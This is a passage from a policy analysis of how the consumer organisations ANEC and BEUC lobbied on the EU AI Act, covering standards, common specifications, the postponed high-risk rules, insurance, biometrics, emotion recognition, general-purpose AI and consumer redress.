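The Commission issued the request on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Parliament had not yet voted on its position. As ANEC had expected, the request had to be changed after the negotiations, and the Commission replaced it in 2025. But the Commission had planned from the start to amend it once the Act was final, and there is no clear sign that the early request stopped legislators from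 changing the text. Waiting until 2024 would also have delayed standards that were late anyway.

ANEC also sought changes to the standards system itself. With funding from the Mercator Foundation, ANEC and BEUC commissioned a study from the law professor Hans Micklitz, *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation* (2023), which set out a way to reform how harmonised standards are made. The study carries a disclaimer that it gives his personal opinion and not the position of ANEC or BEUC. The two organisations gave their own view in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), where they called the system "ill-equipped" for the risks that AI poses to consumers and asked the EU to amend Regulation 1025/2012 to divide roles more clearly.

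### Common specifications and the adopted text

The Commission could bypass the standards bodies by writing technical rules itself, known as common specifications. In July 2021 ANEC supported these as a fallback because CEN and CENELEC could refuse a request to write standards, but it wanted the Commission to consult more widely on each draft than the usual committee of national representatives. Consultation mattered because common specifications would address only one of ANEC and BEUC's two complaints about delegation. Officials would replace the private committee, but Parliament and the Council would still not have decided what counts as unlawful bias.

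Articles 40 and 41 of the Act adopted in 2024 gave ANEC some of what it wanted:

- **International standards:** those involved in standardisation must take account of existing international standards that are consistent with EU values and fundamental rights.
- **Participation:** they must ensure a balanced representation of interests and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders.
- **Common specifications:** the Commission may adopt them if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, fail to follow the request or do not deal adequately with fundamental rights.
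- **Consultation:** the Commission must consult an advisory forum when drafting common specifications. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI have permanent seats there, as does the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, but consumer organisations depend on the Commission appointing them.

ANEC described the wording on participation and international standards as in line with its position. The adopted article on common specifications restricts the Commission more than the 2021 proposal did. The proposal let the Commission adopt such specifications whenever it considered the existing standards insufficient or saw a specific concern about fundamental rights. Under the adopted text, the Commission must first have requested a standard. It must also find that no suitable standard has been cited in the Official Journal and that none is likely to be cited within a reasonable period.

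ANEC lost on its central point. It had not wanted the Commission's standardisation request to cover data bias, but Article 40 tells the Commission to request standards for all the requirements on high-risk systems. Legislators did make Article 10(2)(f) more specific by requiring providers to look for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A standards committee therefore cannot write its own list of prohibited discrimination, but it can still recommend ways to measure bias. The example of the two screening tools shows how much the choice of measure matters.

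Since then, ANEC has mostly tried to improve the standards. In April 2025 it supported the replacement request, which covers the Act's data requirements. In June it commented on two draft standards and asked for stronger wording on rights-based risk assessments. ANEC's account of its projects also describes a checklist it produced to help civil society groups judge whether the standards respect fundamental rights.

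### Late standards and the postponement of the Act

The standards were due in April 2025, and the replacement request moved the deadline to August. By then ANEC did not expect them until 2026. The Act's main requirements for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026. When the Commission sought views on simplifying its digital laws in autumn 2025, ANEC (2025) opposed any postponement of these requirements.

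ANEC argued that standards are voluntary and so cannot be a precondition for legal duties. It added that companies were used to working while standards evolved, and that the risks to consumers already existed. It blamed the delay in the standards partly on the complexity of the subject, but also on inefficient management and "obfuscation" about what the standards should contain and how to draft them.

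The legal point is sound, but ANEC now wrote that the Act set out clear obligations that companies could already act on. In 2021, it and BEUC had complained that the requirements were too vague. The adopted text is clearer than the proposal, though still general. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, had warned that immature standards could make compliance expensive and enforcement inconsistent. Without mature standards, a small recruitment software company would have had to choose its own bias tests and hope that the authorities in each country accepted them.

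The EU postponed the requirements anyway. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The requirements for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and the date for AI in products was also pushed back. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI still took effect in August 2026.

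Critics of the Act were not satisfied either. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the law overregulates and that the amendment mainly gave the EU more time. In October 2026, providers still had no harmonised standard for examining their data for bias.

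## What did ANEC leave to BEUC, and what did the two seek in the negotiations?

In its July 2021 comments, ANEC referred readers to BEUC for three topics: biometrics, the Annex III list of high-risk uses, and consumer rights, including redress. BEUC pursued all three through the negotiations, and in 2023 it also campaigned for rules on generative AI such as ChatGPT. ANEC had views on some of these matters, but it stated them briefly and spent most of 2023 on standards.

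### How they divided the work

BEUC published its full position paper three months after ANEC's referral, so the two had probably agreed early on how to divide the work. Because ANEC co-wrote only the chapter on standards, the rest of BEUC's paper is poor evidence of what ANEC wanted.

ANEC and BEUC divided the work in a similar way in the project financed by the Mercator Foundation, which ended in June 2024. The money allowed ANEC to join two more JTC 21 working groups, on operational and engineering aspects of AI. The two organisations also ran events together, including a workshop for more than 40 people from civil society on barriers to taking part in standards work. In 2023 they persuaded the High-Level Forum on Standardisation, which the Commission had just set up, to examine the use of standards to define fundamental rights.

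ANEC's *List of comments 2023* has more than 30 entries on AI standards but only one on the text of the Act, a set of amendments dated 13 June, the day before Parliament voted. ANEC also commented on the agreement between Parliament's two lead committees, probably in mid-May, judging by the reference number. Only the titles of these two papers are available, but ANEC's *Annual Review 2023-2024* summarises the comments on the agreement in one sentence, about the role of standards in consumer confidence. ANEC may have taken a position on generative AI or insurance that year, but there is no record of one. The 2023 demands described below are BEUC's.

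### What ANEC asked for itself

ANEC's most ambitious demand on consumer rights, made in a footnote, was that the six groups of rights from its 2020 reply should apply to all AI systems. BEUC's October paper used almost identical headings, added one for non-discrimination, and turned them into proposed legal duties. Where ANEC listed a right to "Transparency, Explanation, and Objection", BEUC specified that consumers could ask how a machine had arrived at its result, object to a decision with a significant impact on them, and have a human review it. ANEC shared the general aim, but its comments do not commit it to BEUC's details.

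ANEC also asked for complaint and "redress-by-design" mechanisms, so that people could report a problem with an AI system and get it resolved. It did not describe how these would work. For harm that had already happened, it wanted the EU to update its product liability rules.

Despite its referral to BEUC on biometrics, ANEC itself fully supported the EU data protection authorities' call for a ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces. The proposed ban covered faces, gait, voices and keystrokes, in any context. BEUC wanted an absolute ban for private companies but asked the EU only to "consider" a full ban for public bodies.

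ANEC was less definite about emotion recognition, and did not ask for a specific ban on it in these comments. It doubted that such systems belonged among the low-risk ones, for which the only requirement was to inform people. A notice is of little help if the system's behaviour changes and the notice isn't updated, and the proposal gave consumers no right to opt out. That November, ANEC signed a civil society statement that called for wider prohibitions and for rights and redress, so it endorsed those aims in general terms.

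### BEUC's campaign and the competing texts

BEUC lobbied at each stage. It sent Parliament's lead committees *AI Act consideration of amendments on 30th June* (2022) on the eve of a discussion of amendments. When the committees agreed their text in May 2023, BEUC's *MEPs push for improvement in AI legislation to protect consumers* (2023) praised them for addressing "crucial issues that the Member States ignored". Agence Europe's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations* reported that by July BEUC wanted the final law to follow Parliament on most points.

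Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets the institutions' negotiating texts side by side. The main differences on BEUC's topics were as follows:

| Issue | BEUC | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance as a high-risk use | Underwriting and pricing in general | Life and health, except small firms' own systems | Eligibility for life and health cover | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health |
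| Exemptions from Annex III | None | Output "purely accessory" to a decision | No significant risk, after notifying the authority | Four types of minor task, but never profiling |
| Emotion recognition | Ban, except for health and research | Mostly a duty to inform people | Ban in four settings; otherwise high-risk | Ban at work and in education, with exceptions; otherwise high-risk |
| General-purpose AI | Rules for all generative AI | High-risk requirements, adapted later by the Commission | Duties for all foundation models | Duties for most models, more for the most powerful |
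| Redress | Complaints, explanations, compensation, collective action | Complaints | Complaints, explanations, court action against authorities, collective action | Complaints, explanations, collective action |

### Insurance and the high-risk list

BEUC wanted Annex III to cover AI that insurers use to decide whom to insure and at what price. It pointed to investigations by regulators in Britain and Ireland that found insurers were raising prices for customers who seemed unlikely to switch. BEUC thought the law should prohibit this "loyalty penalty" altogether.

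The governments acted first on insurance, although BEUC complained that they had ignored consumers. In December 2022 the Council added life and health insurance to the high-risk list in Annex III, and the final Act broadly follows its wording. But the regulators had been investigating car and home insurance, which the Act leaves out. An insurer therefore doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements when it uses AI to find loyal motorists who will tolerate a higher premium. The Commission can add uses to the list later, but only within the eight existing areas, a limit BEUC had opposed in 2021.

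BEUC also wanted the Act to regulate recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media. Parliament agreed and put those of very large platforms on the high-risk list, as EIPA's *Protecting fundamental rights in the age of AI* notes. The industry association DOT Europe argued in its *Open Letter AI Act Trilogues* (2023) that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already regulated these systems adequately. The negotiators dropped Parliament's addition.

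### The exemption filter

Under the 2021 proposal, every system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. The Council and Parliament both wanted exceptions. The Council would have exempted a system whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. Parliament would have let providers argue that their system posed no significant risk, but providers would have had to notify the authority, which would have had three months to object.

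This was one of the few points on which BEUC rejected Parliament's text, and it asked for a return to the Commission's original rule. Civil society groups made the same demand in a joint statement, Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023). They blamed the exemption on lobbying by large technology companies and warned that it would undermine the whole law. They were mainly concerned that a company would decide for itself whether the strict rules applied to it.

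There was a reasonable case for some exemption. A program that copies details from scanned application forms into an insurer's database has little influence on premiums, but under the original rule it might have needed the same risk management and documentation as the program that sets them.

The adopted Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk because they do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
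- improve the result of work a human has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a human reviews the result properly
- prepare for an assessment

The form-reading program would probably qualify, but the pricing program would not, because a system that profiles people always remains high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health. DOT Europe had wanted profiling to count only where it had significant legal effects on the person. The negotiators chose the stricter rule, which protects consumers well because scoring an applicant for credit or insurance nearly always involves profiling.

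Providers still judge first whether a system is exempt. The 2024 text required them to document their reasons and register the system, but it dropped Parliament's proposal that they notify an authority and give it time to object. A wrongly exempted system could therefore reach the market before anyone outside the company examined it.

### Biometrics, emotion recognition and manipulation

The 2021 proposal banned only law enforcement, with exceptions, from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as scanning the faces of passers-by. BEUC objected that shops and other private operators could still use it. Parliament's June 2023 text banned real-time use by anyone. EIPA expected a dispute because national governments wanted the police to keep the technology.

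The final ban again covers only law enforcement and still has exceptions. Remote identification by a private company is high-risk, and data protection law also restricts it. Neither BEUC's ban on private use nor the broader one ANEC had supported became law.

BEUC wanted to ban emotion recognition except for health and research purposes. It objected that companies could use people's feelings to manipulate them, for instance by changing an offer in response to a customer's expression. It also argued that the technology might not work, quoting psychologists who had found that one cannot confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl.

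Parliament accepted a ban on emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and schools, and would have made other uses high-risk. Ahead of the third trilogue in autumn 2023, BEUC asked for emotion recognition to be classed as at least high-risk. The adopted Act bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and makes other uses high-risk. A shop may therefore analyse its customers' faces for signs of interest if it tells them and the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.

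This answers ANEC's doubt about the low-risk tier but addresses BEUC's scientific objection less well. A provider can document how often its software correctly identifies a scowl, but that does not show that the person is angry. The definition also covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, so it excludes a chatbot that guesses a customer's mood from typed words.

BEUC had more success with the ban on manipulative AI. The proposal covered only physical and psychological harm, and only where the system was meant to distort behaviour. BEUC wanted the ban to cover economic harm too, giving the example of a system that exploits a gambling addiction, and to apply without proof of intent. The adopted ban covers "significant harm", which can be financial, and applies if a technique has the effect of distorting behaviour. But the separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people protects only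 those who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. BEUC had also wanted it to protect people in temporary distress, such as the recently bereaved.

### General-purpose and generative AI

ANEC made no demands about general-purpose AI in July 2021. BEUC's only mention of it that October was a warning that a general-purpose system might become dangerous after release, and that the Act would then have no quick way to include it. The issue became urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, days before the Council agreed its position.

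The Council wanted general-purpose systems to meet high-risk requirements if customers might use them for high-risk purposes, with the Commission working out the details later. A provider could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. Parliament preferred to regulate foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (Drake and Peets, 2023) describes the committees' version, under which developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data and register their models. Those offering generative AI would also have to prevent illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

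BEUC supported Parliament's approach and wanted the obligations to cover all generative AI. BEUC asked in *AI and Generative AI* (2023) who would be responsible when an AI system's output harmed a consumer. A business that buys a model for its customer service chatbot usually cannot inspect the training data or fix a fault in the model. If the law regulated only the finished chatbot, the obligations would fall on a company that might be unable to meet them.

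In October the negotiators were considering a tiered system, with heavier duties for the most capable or widely used models. BEUC and the technology industry group DOT Europe both criticised the idea on 23 October. BEUC said it was unclear which systems would have to meet which obligations and feared "a weak and unclear approach", according to Agence Europe's *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations*. DOT Europe considered the tiers arbitrary and feared overlapping layers of strict obligations. It argued that the Act should regulate according to risk, and that a model's size or number of users was a poor measure of risk.

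France, Germany and Italy went further in a joint paper that November. They wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and binding rules to cover the applications built on them. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies trying to compete with larger American developers. A week or so later, DOT Europe and other industry associations complained that the proposed rules had unclear definitions and departed from technological neutrality.

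The argument for regulating uses is strong when the same model suggests recipes and screens job applicants, since only the screening is likely to do serious harm. It is weaker when a fault in the model itself appears in every product built on it. Under codes without penalties, businesses buying these models would also have had to rely on the developers' goodwill.

The final Act kept binding rules for general-purpose models, in two tiers. Developers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, respect copyright and summarise their training data, with some relief for open-source models. Models with "systemic risk" also need safety testing, risk reduction and incident reporting. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

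The numerical threshold makes the tiers clearer than BEUC had feared, but it measures computing power rather than danger to consumers. A small model in a companion app for lonely teenagers could do considerable harm and still fall below it. Its developer would not be subject to Parliament's proposed duty to reduce foreseeable risks, unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk or other parts of the Act applied to the app.

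### Complaints, explanations and compensation

The proposal gave consumers no way to act on a breach of the Act. BEUC called them the most vulnerable and least protected party. It wanted them to be able to complain to an authority, go to court and receive compensation. It also wanted companies to run their own complaint systems and reply quickly. Under BEUC's demands, consumer organisations could represent individuals, act in the general interest and bring collective cases under the Representative Actions Directive, the EU's law on group claims by consumers.

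The Council offered only a way to complain to an authority. Parliament added collective action, an explanation of certain decisions and a court remedy against the authority. BEUC supported that remedy so that consumers could hold an authority to account if it failed in its duties. Parliament did not include a general right to compensation.

Suppose an insurer uses a high-risk system to price a woman's health insurance, and she thinks the premium is discriminatory. Under the adopted Act, she can ask the insurer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She can complain to the market surveillance authority, and so can a consumer organisation in its own name, because the Act accepts complaints from legal persons. A qualified organisation can also bring a collective case for her and other customers.

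However, the Act does not give her a right to compensation or a right to take the authority to court if it ignores her. She must rely on other laws for both, such as those on discrimination and data protection. The Act also does not require the insurer to run the complaint system that BEUC wanted, and it does not include ANEC's redress-by-design.

The EU updated its product liability rules, as ANEC had asked. The new directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it could help someone hurt by a faulty household robot, but not a customer who paid too much for insurance.

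### Reactions to the deal

In *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023), BEUC called the December 2023 agreement "underwhelming" given the range of risks to consumers. It welcomed the right to complain, the possibility of collective redress, and the ban on social scoring, which now covered companies as well as public authorities. It criticised the treatment of emotion recognition and the light regulation of AI toys and virtual assistants.

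The wider civil society coalition was also disappointed. Its assessment of the final text, *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (Amnesty International, 2024), compared the law with the groups' collective demands.

ANEC reacted more mildly. After Parliament approved the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act in March 2024, ANEC welcomed both texts "even though they do not fully reflect our positions". On the AI Act, it repeated its reservation about standards and fundamental rights but did not mention insurance, emotion recognition or generative AI.
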